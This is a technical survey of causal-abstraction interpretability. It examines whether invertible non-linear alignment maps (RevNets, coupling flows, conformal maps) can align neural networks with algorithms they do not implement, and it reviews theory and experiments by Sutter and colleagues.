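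The finite case applies to language models with a bounded context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ prompts of 1,000 tokens. This number is finite, so the tube argument covers every prompt that fits in the context. The case is different for text of unbounded length if we look only at the last token's hidden state. In a typical transformer with normalisation, each layer adds a vector of limited length, so the states of all possible prompts lie in a bounded region. Infinitely many distinct points in a bounded region must accumulate somewhere, and a continuous φ is more constrained there.

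### Maps too rigid to bend

To block the finite-point argument, a class of maps has to preserve some relation between points. *An invitation to multisymplectic geometry* (2018) contains a simple example, in which the space is divided into sheets, like the pages of a book, and every map has to carry whole sheets to whole sheets. Two points that start on the same sheet then always land on a common sheet. To impose such a condition on φ, however, researchers would need to know in advance which hidden states belong together, which is what they are trying to discover.

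Distance is a relation that requires no such knowledge. An isometry is a map that preserves the distance between every two points, and every isometry of the whole space has the form φ(h) = Rh + b, where R is an orthogonal matrix and b is a fixed vector. If we subtract a constant so that φ(0) = 0, then φ preserves lengths as well as distances. It therefore preserves inner products, because 2⟨a, b⟩ = |a|² + |b|² − |a − b|². So φ maps the coordinate axes to another set of perpendicular axes, and the inner products of any other point with the original axes determine where φ sends it. Adding b back shifts the coordinates inside each block by a constant, which doesn't affect any swap. Isometries thus give exactly the alignments that DAS already searches with orthogonal matrices.

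It doesn't help to require only that φ looks like a rotation close up, with a different rotation allowed at each point. Buchholz and colleagues explain this using the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that describes a map's local behaviour. If a continuously differentiable map has an orthogonal Jacobian at every point of a connected region, it is one fixed rotation or reflection plus a shift. They compare such maps to solids that can move but not deform. They also cite results in mechanics showing that if the Jacobian is close to a rotation everywhere, the whole map is close to a single rotation.

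Conformal maps are slightly freer. They preserve angles but may enlarge or shrink the space by different factors at different points. In three or more dimensions this freedom turns out to be small. Liouville's theorem, which Buchholz and colleagues state in modern form, shows that every conformal map on a connected open region can be written as

f(x) = b + αA(x − a)/|x − a|^ε, with ε equal to 0 or 2

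where A is an orthogonal matrix, α is a number, and a and b are fixed vectors. If ε = 0, f is a rotation or reflection with a uniform rescaling and a shift. If ε = 2, it also includes an inversion, which sends points near a very far away and distant points close to b.

An alignment map has to be defined on the whole space, and the inversion is undefined at a, so ε must be 0. Conformal bijections of the whole space therefore produce the same alignments as orthogonal matrices. In the plane, conformal maps of a region form a much larger family, but the same conclusion holds for conformal bijections of the whole plane, by a classical result of complex analysis.

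Researchers could avoid this conclusion by defining φ only on the bounded region that their hidden states occupy and placing a outside it, but they would gain little. By our count, the formula has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 adjustable numbers in d dimensions, which is 153 for a layer of 16 neurons. An orthogonal matrix of that size already has 120, and the extra 33 cannot store the answers to thousands of arbitrary swaps.

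### The same question in independent component analysis

Statisticians met this problem long before interpretability researchers did. In independent component analysis (ICA), d independent sources s pass through an unknown map f, and the researcher tries to recover them from the mixtures x = f(s) alone. The mixtures determine the sources up to order and scale if f is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, but not if f is non-linear.

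According to Buchholz and colleagues, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed this in 1999 with two general constructions. In one of them, we start with sources spread evenly over a cube and rotate the space around a point inside it, by an angle that depends on the distance from that point and falls to zero before reaching the nearest wall. Each sphere around the point only turns, so the sources stay evenly spread and independent. But the new coordinates mix the old ones, and we cannot tell from the distribution of x which set is the true one.

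Buchholz and colleagues then ask what restrictions on f make the sources recoverable. For three or more dimensions, the table lists their answers alongside those to the finite-point question.

| Class of maps | Jacobian at each point | Carries any finite list to any other | ICA recovers the sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffeomorphisms | invertible | yes | no |
| Volume-preserving | determinant 1 | yes | no |
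| Orthogonal coordinates | columns at right angles | not settled | only in a local sense |
| Conformal | a rotation or reflection times a scale factor | no | yes |
| Linear | the same everywhere | no | yes |

The positive results for linear and conformal maps allow at most one Gaussian source, and the conformal result also assumes that the sources' densities are smooth somewhere. The negative result for volume-preserving maps holds even if the researcher knows the distribution of the sources. Buchholz and colleagues prove it with a flow that preserves volume and probability by running along surfaces of equal probability density.

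The orthogonal-coordinate class is the most interesting for alignment maps because it lies between the linear maps and all the diffeomorphisms. Polar coordinates belong to it because circles around the origin cross the rays at right angles. Smooth, invertible relabelling of single coordinates keeps a map in the class, and it changes no intervention when each block has one coordinate. Buchholz and colleagues prove that no smooth deformation of such an f in the interior of the cube keeps it in the class and leaves the distribution of x unchanged. They do not rule out a completely different solution elsewhere in the class, and they write that the class's rigidity is not well understood. Whether the class excludes trivial alignments is therefore an open question.

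The geometric results apply directly to alignment maps, since Liouville's theorem and the flows are facts about maps of space in general. The guarantees of recovery do not carry over, for two reasons. First, they assume that independent sources produced the data through a map in the chosen class, but a network comes with no such sources, and the variables of an algorithm often depend on each other. Second, they guarantee that a solution is essentially unique if it exists, while the problem with trivial alignments is that a solution exists for an algorithm the network does not run. Two rival algorithms could each have exactly one alignment in a class, and we would still not know which one the network runs.

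Alignment research has evidence that ICA lacks, because an alignment must predict the network's output after every swap, while ICA uses only the distribution of x. A twist like the one in the cube usually changes which hidden states share a block value, so it can lower the IIA and be detected that way.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, connect the two fields. Some methods related to ICA recover whole blocks of coordinates but leave the coordinates inside each block undetermined. Zaghw and colleagues start from an exact causal abstraction in which each variable has its own block. They find that the bijections of the representation that preserve every abstraction built on those blocks are those that apply any bijection within each block and then permute the coordinates, with each block's new position recorded. This result agrees with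 the derivation in the first section and does not require the bijections to be continuous.

Mixing blocks breaks at least one abstraction. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are binary variables in separate blocks, a map can mix them by sending (x₁, x₂) to (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂), where ⊕ is exclusive-or. Setting x₁ to 0 then means copying the second new coordinate into the first, rather than setting a block to a fixed value. But an abstraction can still hold after some mixing. If the algorithm's variables are x₁ ⊕ x₂ and x₃ ⊕ x₄, adding x₃ to both x₁ and x₂ mixes the blocks, but the two additions cancel in x₁ ⊕ x₂. Two alignment maps can therefore support the same algorithm even if no relabelling within blocks turns one into the other.

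Zaghw and colleagues illustrated the theorem with small autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, trained on synthetic observations. They translated interventions on a concept into edits of a block in one autoencoder, then transferred the edits to others through maps fitted block by block. The normalised squared error of the edited outputs was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstructions. This result is encouraging, but the setting was favourable. The architecture matched the process that generated the data, and only four of the ten other autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to be included. The theorem also assumes a correct abstraction. If we started from a trivial alignment that met the theorem's conditions, every transformation in the class would also preserve that alignment.

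## What can normalizing flows and reversible networks express?

Researchers cannot search over all diffeomorphisms in practice, so they train a network whose layers are invertible by design and use it as φ. Most such architectures come from work on normalizing flows, which are models that use a learned invertible map to turn a complicated probability distribution into a simple one, usually a Gaussian. Each architecture can represent only some diffeomorphisms, so it might exclude trivial alignments that the full class allows. The architecture that Sutter and colleagues used for their non-linear maps does not exclude them, because three of its layers can map any finite list of points to any other.

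### Reversible residual layers

That architecture is the reversible residual network, or RevNet, from Gomez, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *The Reversible Residual Network*. Each layer splits its input into two parts, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂)
y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁)

where F and G are ordinary neural networks. To invert the layer, we subtract the same terms in reverse order:

x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁)
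x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂)

F and G don't need to be invertible themselves. For example, let F(x) = x² and G(y) = |y|, neither of which is one-to-one. The input (2, 3) gives y₁ = 2 + 9 = 11 and y₂ = 3 + 11 = 14. Reversing the steps gives x₂ = 14 − 11 = 3 and then x₁ = 11 − 9 = 2.

Gomez and colleagues used reversible networks to save memory during training, because a reversible network can recompute its hidden states instead of storing them. Reversibility barely reduced accuracy. On the ImageNet image-classification benchmark, their network had an error of 23.10%, compared with 23.01% for a comparable ordinary network. Inversion is exact in theory, but rounding errors build up in 32-bit arithmetic.

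Each of the two steps is a coupling layer, because it adds a function of one part of the vector to the other part. The Jacobian of each step is triangular with ones on its diagonal, so its determinant is 1. A RevNet is a composition of these steps, so its Jacobian also has determinant 1, and it preserves volume at any depth.

The smooth map that aligned the four-input network with the wrong algorithm is a single reversible layer, up to rescaling. With x₁ = h₁, x₂ = h₂, F = −g and G(y) = −10y/11, y₁ is the first latent coordinate u, and y₂ is the second latent coordinate divided by 11. Rescaling a block does not change any intervention, so one reversible layer reaches an IIA of 1 on a network that does not implement the algorithm.

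Our own derivation below extends this to any finite list of points and any equally long list of targets. It uses five coupling steps, which fit into three reversible layers.

1. Add a linear function of x₂ to x₁ so that no two points have the same x₁. A randomly chosen linear function works with probability one.
2. Now x₁ identifies the point, so G can give each point an x₂ that no other point has.
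3. Now x₂ identifies the point, so F can set x₁ to any value we like. Choose the target's x₁ plus the linear function from step 1 applied to the target's x₂. These values are again all different.
4. Use G to set x₂ to its target value.
5. Subtract the linear function of x₂, which leaves x₁ at its target value.

F and G must take prescribed values at every point on the list, and a wide enough network can do this exactly. For a trivial alignment with n inputs and one variable, the list has n² points. With three or more layers, the size and steepness of F and G therefore determine which trivial alignments are available. Sutter and colleagues used ten layers with a hidden size of 16 on their small network, and a hidden size of 64 on language models.

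### Affine coupling, residual and continuous-time layers

An affine coupling layer rescales as well as shifts:

y₁ = x₁
y₂ = x₂ ⊙ exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

Here s and t are neural networks, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The exponential is never zero, so we can recover x₂ by subtracting t(x₁) and dividing by exp(s(x₁)). The determinant is the exponential of the sum of the coordinates of s(x₁). It varies with x₁, so the layer can expand one region and compress another, which a RevNet cannot do.

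Each layer of an invertible residual network transforms the whole vector x into y = x + f(x), where f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. Two different inputs can't produce the same output, because their values under f differ by less than the inputs themselves do, so adding f can't cancel the difference. The inverse has no formula, but it can be computed by starting with any x and repeatedly replacing it with y − f(x), as *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) describes. The error shrinks exponentially with the number of repetitions. In the experiments of *How Regularization Terms Make Invertible Neural Networks Bayesian Point Estimators* (2025), 10 to 20 repetitions were usually enough.

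*Invertible Residual Networks* (2018) shows that the Lipschitz constant is at most 1 + L for such a layer and at most 1/(1 − L) for its inverse. The distortion of one layer is therefore at most (1 + L)/(1 − L), which is 19 when L = 0.9. Coupling layers have no such built-in limit.

In a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation), a network f gives the velocity of the state, dx/dt = f(x, t). The state moves continuously at this velocity for a fixed time, and running time backwards undoes the movement. The tube flows in the previous section, which moved one point at a time, were of this kind, with a velocity designed by hand. An invertible residual layer resembles one discrete time step of such a flow.

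### Reflections, and why they don't matter here

Neural ODEs and invertible residual networks cannot represent some maps without extra dimensions. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Approximation Capabilities of Neural ODEs and Invertible Residual Networks*, prove this for any map that keeps every point of a dividing surface fixed but moves some point from one side to the other. Mirror reflections are examples, including x → −x on the line. An invertible residual layer cannot represent x → −x because it never reverses the order of two points on the line. In a neural ODE, the path from x to −x would have to cross the path of the point that stays at 0.

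Zhang and colleagues also trained a five-block invertible residual network to map x to −x for values between −10 and 10. Its mean squared error was 33.39, about the same as outputting 0 for every input. When they appended a coordinate that was always zero, the error fell below 10⁻¹⁰, because the network could then rotate the line in the plane instead of reversing it within one dimension.

This limitation excludes no alignment map, up to equivalence. The argument for this is our own. Flipping the sign of one latent coordinate only relabels values within a block, so it changes no intervention. If φ mirrors the space, one flip gives an equivalent map that doesn't. Any diffeomorphism of the whole space that does not mirror it can be deformed smoothly into the identity, which is a standard result in differential topology. That deformation defines a velocity field, which a neural ODE can follow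 if its time-dependent f is flexible enough.

Zhang and colleagues show that a neural ODE can represent any homeomorphism h on p-dimensional inputs if the inputs are padded with p zeros. They claim that invertible residual networks with the same padding can represent h whenever it is Lipschitz, using more layers for a larger Lipschitz constant. Their proof also needs the inverse of h to be Lipschitz, a condition the theorem omits. For instance, x³ is Lipschitz on the interval from −1 to 1, but its inverse is not. A finite stack of invertible residual layers always has a Lipschitz inverse, so it can approximate x³ but cannot represent it exactly.

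### Approximating a map is not approximating a distribution

In theorems about neural architectures, "universal" can mean several things. Let f be the target map and K a closed, bounded region. An architecture is sup-universal if it can approximate f with arbitrarily small maximum error on K. It is Lᵖ-universal if it can make the integral of the p-th power of the error over K arbitrarily small, which still allows large errors on a small part of K. It is distributionally universal if it can transform one probability distribution into something arbitrarily close to any other, regardless of where it sends individual points.

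The last sense is much weaker. A Gaussian that is equally wide in every direction looks the same after any rotation, so the identity and a 90-degree rotation match the same target distribution perfectly while sending almost every point to different places. *Distribution learning via neural differential equations* (2025) points out that universal approximation of distributions does not require universal approximation of functions. An alignment depends on which hidden states share a block value, so only results about maps apply to it directly.

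*Coupling-based Invertible Neural Networks Are Universal Diffeomorphism Approximators* (Teshima, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2020) proves the main result about maps, which is that affine coupling layers, combined with invertible linear layers, are Lᵖ-universal for diffeomorphisms with two continuous derivatives in two or more dimensions. The proof breaks a diffeomorphism into simpler maps that each change one coordinate, then approximates those maps with couplings that act like step functions. *Universal approximation property of invertible neural networks* (Ishikawa, Teshima and colleagues, 2022) extends the framework to neural ODEs. *Universality of parametric Coupling Flows over parametric diffeomorphisms* (2022) proves a stronger version, in which the derivatives also converge, for a generalised coupling flow.

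RevNets use only additive coupling, so they can approximate only maps that preserve volume. *Approximation capabilities of measure-preserving neural networks* (Zhu, Jin and Tang, 2021) shows that, in two or more dimensions, such networks can approximate in the Lᵖ norm every bounded, one-to-one, volume-preserving map on a bounded, closed region.

Preserving volume seriously limits the distributions a flow can represent. Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows*, prove that volume-preserving flows are not universal under the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual training loss for flows. The model's density at a point equals the Gaussian's density at the matching latent point, times a constant. The flow can move regions of high density, but it can't change how much volume lies above each density level, except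 through that constant. If the flow is also a diffeomorphism, its distribution has a single peak because the Gaussian has one. This result does not contradict that of Zhu and colleagues, whose targets are volume-preserving maps, and it does not rule out any trivial alignment on finitely many inputs.

| Layers | What they can approximate | Sense | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine coupling with linear layers | diffeomorphisms with two continuous derivatives | Lᵖ | Teshima and colleagues |
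| Two more flexible couplings (deep sigmoidal, sum-of-squares polynomial) | the same | sup | Teshima and colleagues |
| Additive coupling | bounded, one-to-one, volume-preserving maps | Lᵖ | Zhu and colleagues |
| Affine coupling, each block bi-Lipschitz | distributions with a continuous density, positive everywhere, and finite mean and variance | distributional, in a measure of their own | Draxler and colleagues |
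| Any volume-preserving flow | not every distribution | KL divergence | Draxler and colleagues |

The Lᵖ results don't settle whether a flow can realise a trivial alignment. A finite list of hidden states has no volume, so a map could be close to the target map in Lᵖ and still be wrong at every state on the list. The five-step construction shows that a flow can, because it sends every listed state exactly to its target.

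Draxler and colleagues also object that earlier universality proofs rely on badly conditioned networks, with couplings that approximate step functions. In their construction, each block rotates the data and then gives one half of the coordinates a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every value of the other half. Every block obeys the same bi-Lipschitz bound. They measure convergence by how much one more block could still reduce the loss, and they conjecture that the KL divergence also goes to zero. The theorem doesn't limit the number of blocks, so the whole map can still be very steep. If each block and its inverse stretch distances by at most a factor L, the distortion bound for n blocks is L²ⁿ.

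More recent work refines the distributional results without changing the overall conclusion. *STARFlow* (2025) studies blocks that shift and rescale each coordinate according to the ones before it. One block is not universal for densities, two with opposite orderings are universal in all but one coordinate, and three or more are universal in all of them. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that no diffeomorphism can change the topology of a distribution. The Lipschitz constant of the map or of its inverse must therefore grow without limit as the map brings a Gaussian closer to separate pieces or to a shape with a hole. *POD-CNF* (2026) similarly finds that distributions in separate pieces generally require Jacobians that are increasingly close to singular. Unrestricted flows can still be universal because nothing limits how much they distort.

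### Reading from a state and writing to it

The five-step construction is still a lookup table over individual inputs. Coupling layers can also produce a more compact trivial alignment that works on new inputs, if the layer has a spare direction, meaning one in which the observed hidden states do not vary. The construction below is our own, but Zhang and colleagues use a similar technique, in which they store a displacement in the extra zero coordinates, move the state by it and then erase it.

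Write each hidden state as (a, b, s). The later layers compute the output from a, b holds other information about the input, and s is the spare coordinate, which is 0 on every observed state. The first coupling layer reads V from b with some function r and writes the result into the spare coordinate:

u = s + r(b)

Reading a variable accurately doesn't give us control over what the network does with it. If we take u as V's block, the block now carries V exactly and would pass a test based only on decoding. To swap V, we replace the base's u with the source's and invert the layer. This leaves a and b as they were in the base and changes the spare coordinate from 0 to r(b_source) − r(b_base). If the later layers ignore the spare coordinate, the swap never changes the output.

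The second coupling layer provides the control. It changes a according to what the first layer wrote:

z = a − c(u, b)

The complete alignment map is φ(a, b, s) = (z, b, u). Swapping u now leaves z and b at their base values, and inverting φ gives

a′ = a_base + c(V_source, b_base) − c(V_base, b_base)

The last two terms are a steering displacement, which moves the state towards a different output. We choose c(v, b) to be a value of a for which the later layers give the output that the algorithm predicts when V = v and b records the rest of the input.

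For a concrete case, add a third neuron, always 0 and ignored by the later layers, to the earlier four-input network. There, the sign of h₁ gives the answer, and h₂ = 1 + 2p + q records both bits. The algorithm's V is p, so let r(h₂) = p, and let

c(u, h₂) = (1 − 2u)(1 − 2q)

where q is also a function of h₂. This is 1 when u = q and −1 when u is the other bit, so z = 0 on all four inputs.

For example, the base (0, 0) has hidden state (1, 1, 0), and the source (1, 0) has hidden state (−1, 3, 0). The algorithm compares V = 1 with q = 0 and predicts False. With only the first layer, the swap produces (1, 1, 1), and the network still outputs True. With both layers, h₁ becomes c(1, 1) = −1, the hidden state is (−1, 1, 1), and the network outputs False. Over all sixteen combinations of source and base, reading alone gives an IIA of 0.5, and reading followed by steering gives 1.

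A RevNet with fixed halves can do this in one layer if it has two spare coordinates. F writes p into one and q into the other, and G then uses both to change h₁.

### When does the displacement work?

For a general network, the construction needs four things:

- The layer must retain V in b, in a form that r can read.
- b must also retain whatever else the algorithm needs, because c has no other way to find out which output to produce.
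- Moving a must be enough to reach every required output while b stays at its base value. This is stricter than the reachability assumption in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, which lets the whole hidden state change.
- The later layers must tolerate the leftover in the spare coordinate, which no real input produces.

None of these conditions requires the network to use V, and in the four-input example it doesn't.

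The result is different if c may depend only on u and not on b. The displacement is then the same for every base with the same V, like the fixed steering vectors that researchers add to a language model's hidden states to change its behaviour. In the example, changing V from 0 to 1 must lower h₁ when q = 0 and raise it when q = 1, so no fixed displacement works. If one did work for every base, the later layers would have to be combining V with q themselves, which would be much better evidence for the algorithm. The trivial alignment was possible because c depended on b, which moved the comparison from the network into φ.

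New inputs won't necessarily expose the problem, because r and c depend only on p and q, whereas the earlier lookup table needed a separate entry for every pair of inputs. Like g in the earlier smooth map, r and c can also stay constant when h₂ changes slightly.

The map is also less steep, because c changes by 2 over a distance of 1, whereas the smooth map for two neurons had to change by 2 over a distance of 1/11. A spare direction therefore reduces the distortion a trivial alignment needs, as well as making it easier to generalise. Choosing a flow for φ guarantees an inverse, but it excludes this alignment only if the flow's networks are too small or not steep enough to compute r and c.

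## How far did limiting the size of the map help in experiments?

In the experiments of Sutter and colleagues, limiting the size of the map stopped some trivial alignments but did not reliably separate the right algorithm from a wrong one. With orthogonal maps, the experiments could distinguish two algorithms in networks trained to run one of them, while large reversible maps aligned the networks almost perfectly with both. Between these extremes, the result depended on the map's depth and width, but also on the number of training examples, the optimiser and the numerical precision.

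### Hierarchical equality

Sutter and colleagues tried three kinds of map on a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons, which solved the task with over 99% accuracy. The identity map leaves the neurons unchanged, and a greedy search chooses the neurons for each block. The orthogonal maps are the ones used in DAS, and the non-linear maps are ten-layer RevNets. They trained each map on 1,280,000 interventions and measured its IIA on 10,000 new ones. The main results are the best of ten runs.

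The identity map generally did worst. For the algorithms with one or two equality variables, the orthogonal maps had a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in 2023. The RevNets had a near-perfect IIA in all three layers. A researcher using only orthogonal maps might conclude that the third layer no longer holds the equalities separately, but would conclude the opposite using only RevNets. We can't tell from IIA alone whether the RevNet found the equalities in a non-linear code or rebuilt them from other information.

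With the most flexible map, the first layer of a network with random weights reached an IIA of over 0.8 for the algorithm with both equality variables. A random network has not learned to compare anything, so the map itself must have computed the comparison. With simpler maps, IIA became high only gradually as the network trained, which is what should happen under a good restriction.

When Sutter and colleagues applied a one-layer RevNet to the trained network, IIA rose with both the hidden size and the number of latent coordinates in each block. A limit on F and G therefore restricts the map less if the researcher can enlarge the blocks.

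### The algorithm that did not align

In the trained network, none of the three kinds of map aligned the algorithm that only copies x₁, and IIA stayed near 0.5 for all of them. Some alignment appeared during the first half of training, mainly in the third layer, and then faded.

Sutter and colleagues suggest that the RevNet was too small to use the information about x₁ that remained in the hidden states. Their evidence is that the same RevNet could fit 1,000 training examples but not 1,280,000.

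Our own rough count fits this explanation. If F and G each have one hidden layer of 16 units, ten reversible layers have 5,600 adjustable numbers, which is more than five for each of the 1,000 examples. At 32 bits each, they hold about 180,000 bits, far too few to store 1,280,000 unrelated yes-or-no answers, so with that many examples the map can succeed only by learning a rule.

In the first layer, however, a simple rule probably exists, though this derivation is also our own. The paper defines the first hidden state as W₀x, before any activation function. W₀ is a 16 × 16 matrix, so if it is invertible, its inverse recovers all four objects from the hidden state. Suppose V's block has eight coordinates and holds x₁ and x₃, and the other eight hold x₂ and x₄ − x₃. After a swap, the first and third objects come from the source and the second comes from the base. The difference x₄ − x₃ also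 keeps its value from the base, so the right pair matches exactly when it matched in the base.

Decoding then gives the hidden state that an input with these four objects would produce. The network should give the answer the algorithm predicts, provided it can handle an x₄ somewhat outside its usual range. This alignment would also be genuine, because the first layer only recodes the input and the network compares x₁ with x₂ later.

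The map is linear but in general not orthogonal, so DAS would usually miss it. But if each block is one half of the vector, a RevNet can almost always represent the alignment with a single reversible layer whose F and G are linear, up to relabelling within the blocks. Sixteen ReLU units are enough to compute any linear function of eight numbers. If the code follows the paper's definition, the IIA of about 0.5 in the first layer therefore comes from a failed search rather than a map that was too small. The search may have failed because the first layer shrinks some differences between inputs very strongly, so the inverse has to be steep.

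### Language models of four sizes

The second task is the sentence completion with people's names. The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. If a story introduces Juana and then Kristi, and Kristi is the giver, the order is ABBA and the answer is Juana. If Juana is the giver, the order is ABAB and the answer is Kristi. Copying the variable's value from an ABAB source into an ABBA base should therefore change the answer from the base's first name to its second.

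Sutter and colleagues used four models from Pythia, a family of open language models with published training checkpoints. They intervened in the middle layer, and V's block was half of the hidden state. The table shows how the results for the largest model, which has 410 million parameters, changed with the map. This model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. We calculated the maps' parameter counts ourselves, assuming that F and G each have one hidden layer of 64 units.

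| Map | Adjustable numbers | IIA over the model's training |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal matrix | 524,000 | follows the model's own accuracy, close to perfect only at the end |
| RevNet, 1 layer | 132,000 | perfect, but only later in training |
| RevNet, 2 layers | 264,000 | perfect, but only later in training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | 529,000 | near-perfect early on, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 8 layers | 1,058,000 | near-perfect at every step, including random weights |

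Among the RevNets, a tighter limit helped, since the maps with one or two layers could not align the model at the start of its training. But the number of parameters does not explain the difference between RevNets and orthogonal matrices, because the four-layer RevNet has about as many parameters as the orthogonal matrix and still aligned the model before the model could do the task. After a swap with an orthogonal matrix, the change in the hidden state is always a fixed linear function of the difference between source and base. With a RevNet, the change can also depend on the rest of the base, as the steering displacement in the previous section required.

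The dip at step 1,000 may have come from the model instead of the map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the model was relying mostly on the frequency of single words at that point. If it largely ignored context, its hidden states would have contained less information for the map to use.

Something similar may have happened in the two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The RevNets aligned both perfectly at random initialisation but less well after full training. Sutter and colleagues think the hidden states of these models end up pointing in similar directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information needed for the alignment. If so, a size limit can make a trained network harder to align than a random one, for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

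Orthogonal maps gave the most sensible results, but their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may also have supplied part of the computation. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear representation hypothesis because linear IIA closely matches the model's performance, but they say they cannot justify this intuition formally.

They compare the problem to an older debate about probes, classifiers that researchers train to read a variable from hidden states. A powerful probe can memorise the answers, so high accuracy doesn't show that the network uses the variable. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or reporting its accuracy with its complexity, but they never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

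### New names as a test

Sutter and colleagues tested the 410-million-parameter model on new names, and RevNets could align the fully trained version but not the random one. This test distinguished the two versions better than most limits on the map did. An orthogonal map also reached a reasonably high IIA on the fully trained version.

The depth of the RevNets in this test is unclear, because the paper gives their size as K = 1 without defining K. RevNets with the same settings could align most of the models when the names overlapped, so the new names are probably why they failed on the random model.

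A more important limitation is that Sutter and colleagues tried only one algorithm on this task. Their result distinguishes a trained model from a random one, but it doesn't show whether the test can tell a right algorithm from a wrong one. A wrong algorithm might also align with the trained model on new names, if the model stores the information that the algorithm needs in the same way for every name.

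### Networks trained to run a known algorithm

The most informative experiment uses networks whose algorithm the researchers chose in advance. The task has six objects. Let p, q and r be the truth values of x₁ = x₂, x₃ = x₄ and x₅ = x₆. The correct answer is (p and q) or (q and r), which the distributive law of logic turns into q and (p or r). This gives two algorithms that agree on every input:

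- And-Or-And stores "p and q" and "q and r", then checks whether at least one of them is true.
- And-Or stores q and "p or r", then checks whether both are true.

Sutter and colleagues first trained networks with three hidden layers of 24 neurons on the task alone. With orthogonal maps, And-Or aligned better than And-Or-And, especially in the later layers, where the IIA of And-Or-And fell towards 0.5. Ten-layer RevNets aligned both algorithms almost perfectly with every layer, and their IIA often exceeded 0.8 even on random networks.

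Small RevNets with one layer and a hidden size of only 4 already reached near-perfect IIA for And-Or-And, while And-Or never reached a perfect IIA in the second layer at any hidden size. Orthogonal maps and small RevNets are both restricted classes, yet they seem to favour opposite algorithms. Sutter and colleagues hypothesise that the network may first encode And-Or-And linearly and later switch to a non-linear code. Nobody knows which algorithm these networks run, so we can't say which class of maps is right.

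Sutter and colleagues then trained other networks to implement one of the two algorithms in the second layer. They fixed φ to the identity, gave each variable a block of 12 neurons, and adjusted the network's weights until swapping those blocks had the same effects as swapping the variables in the algorithm. A quarter of the training examples had no intervention, a quarter had only the first variable swapped, a quarter had only the second swapped, and a quarter had both swapped. Every network answered more than 99.9% of inputs correctly. They then froze the networks and searched for alignments with both algorithms.

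| Algorithm built into the second layer | IIA of the right algorithm, identity and orthogonal maps | IIA of the wrong algorithm, identity and orthogonal maps | Ten-layer RevNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | perfect | about 0.75 | almost no difference between the two |
| And-Or | perfect | about 0.65 | perfect for both |

The orthogonal maps identify the right algorithm in both networks, but the RevNets don't. Memorisation can't explain the RevNets' result, because the inputs are random vectors and the IIA is measured on new interventions. The RevNets learned a rule that generalises but still supports the wrong algorithm.

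Our own argument shows that the rule must use information beyond the two And-Or-And variables. Suppose only the middle pair matches in one base input, and only the left pair matches in another. Both And-Or-And variables are False for each input. If we swap in a True value of "p or r", And-Or predicts True for the first base and False for the second. A layer that held only the two And-Or-And variables would have the same hidden state for both bases, so no bijection could get both answers right.

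If p, q and r were independent and each were true half the time, the best possible IIA for And-Or in such a layer would be 13/16, or about 0.81. The experiment sampled its inputs differently, so its limit would not be exactly this, but it would still be below 1. The second layer must therefore hold more than its two assigned variables. This is not surprising, because the training rewarded correct outputs after swaps and did nothing to remove extra information. The RevNets could use this extra information much better than the orthogonal maps.

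This also suggests why the wrong distributive-law algorithm aligned on new inputs while the copy of x₁ did not. The wrong algorithm needs only a few truth values, which are easy to separate in the network's hidden states. Copying x₁ requires the exact object, which the trained network stores only in very small differences between hidden states. A map of limited size is therefore most likely to align a wrong algorithm when the algorithm's variables are simple functions of the input that the network retains, and researchers are most likely to propose algorithms of this kind.

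### Later work mostly keeps to linear maps

Nobody seems to have independently replicated these experiments yet. Most later studies avoid the problem by using linear maps. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) searches with an orthogonal matrix and takes a high IIA to mean that the model faithfully implements the hypothesis. That interpretation depends on the restriction to orthogonal maps, since a large enough RevNet can reach a high IIA on a random network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes φ in general terms but restricts it to invertible matrices, a wider class than the orthogonal matrices because it includes shears.

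*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses Boundless DAS, also with an orthogonal matrix, to look for the carry in column-by-column arithmetic. The search trains on 1,024 pairs of problems. With about that many, the RevNet of Sutter and colleagues could memorise a wrong algorithm. A separate set of 64 pairs guards against such memorisation, although accuracy measured on so few pairs has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points.

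*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that one team made significant gains in locating causal variables by using low-dimensional and non-linear projections. Without a comparison on random networks, such a gain could come from a better description of the model or from a map that computes more of the algorithm itself. *Parasite Features* (2026), which studies causal abstraction through spurious pathways, starts from the same general definition of an alignment map as Sutter and colleagues.

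Restricting maps to linear ones may lose little in language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model was then known to realise a causal variable in a non-linear representation. It also describes onion codes in small recurrent networks as clearly non-linear, so researchers can't assume that linear maps are always enough.

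### Why depth and width are a weak limit

Researchers who want a non-linear map have to choose its depth and width, but these choices don't determine which alignments a search will find. Three wide reversible layers are enough, in principle, for a trivial alignment. Sutter and colleagues' smaller maps often failed, but several of the reasons had little to do with size.

Whether the ten-layer RevNet was too small for the copying algorithm depended partly on how many training examples it had to fit. By our count, the eight-layer map for the 410-million-parameter model had about a million adjustable parameters, roughly one for each training intervention.

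The results also depend on how the map is optimised. On the randomly initialised 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 training steps and then dropped suddenly. The whole run took about 7,800 steps, or two passes through a million interventions in batches of 256. If Sutter and colleagues had stopped after one and a half passes, they would have recorded a failure, and a reader might have concluded that a map of this size cannot align a random model.

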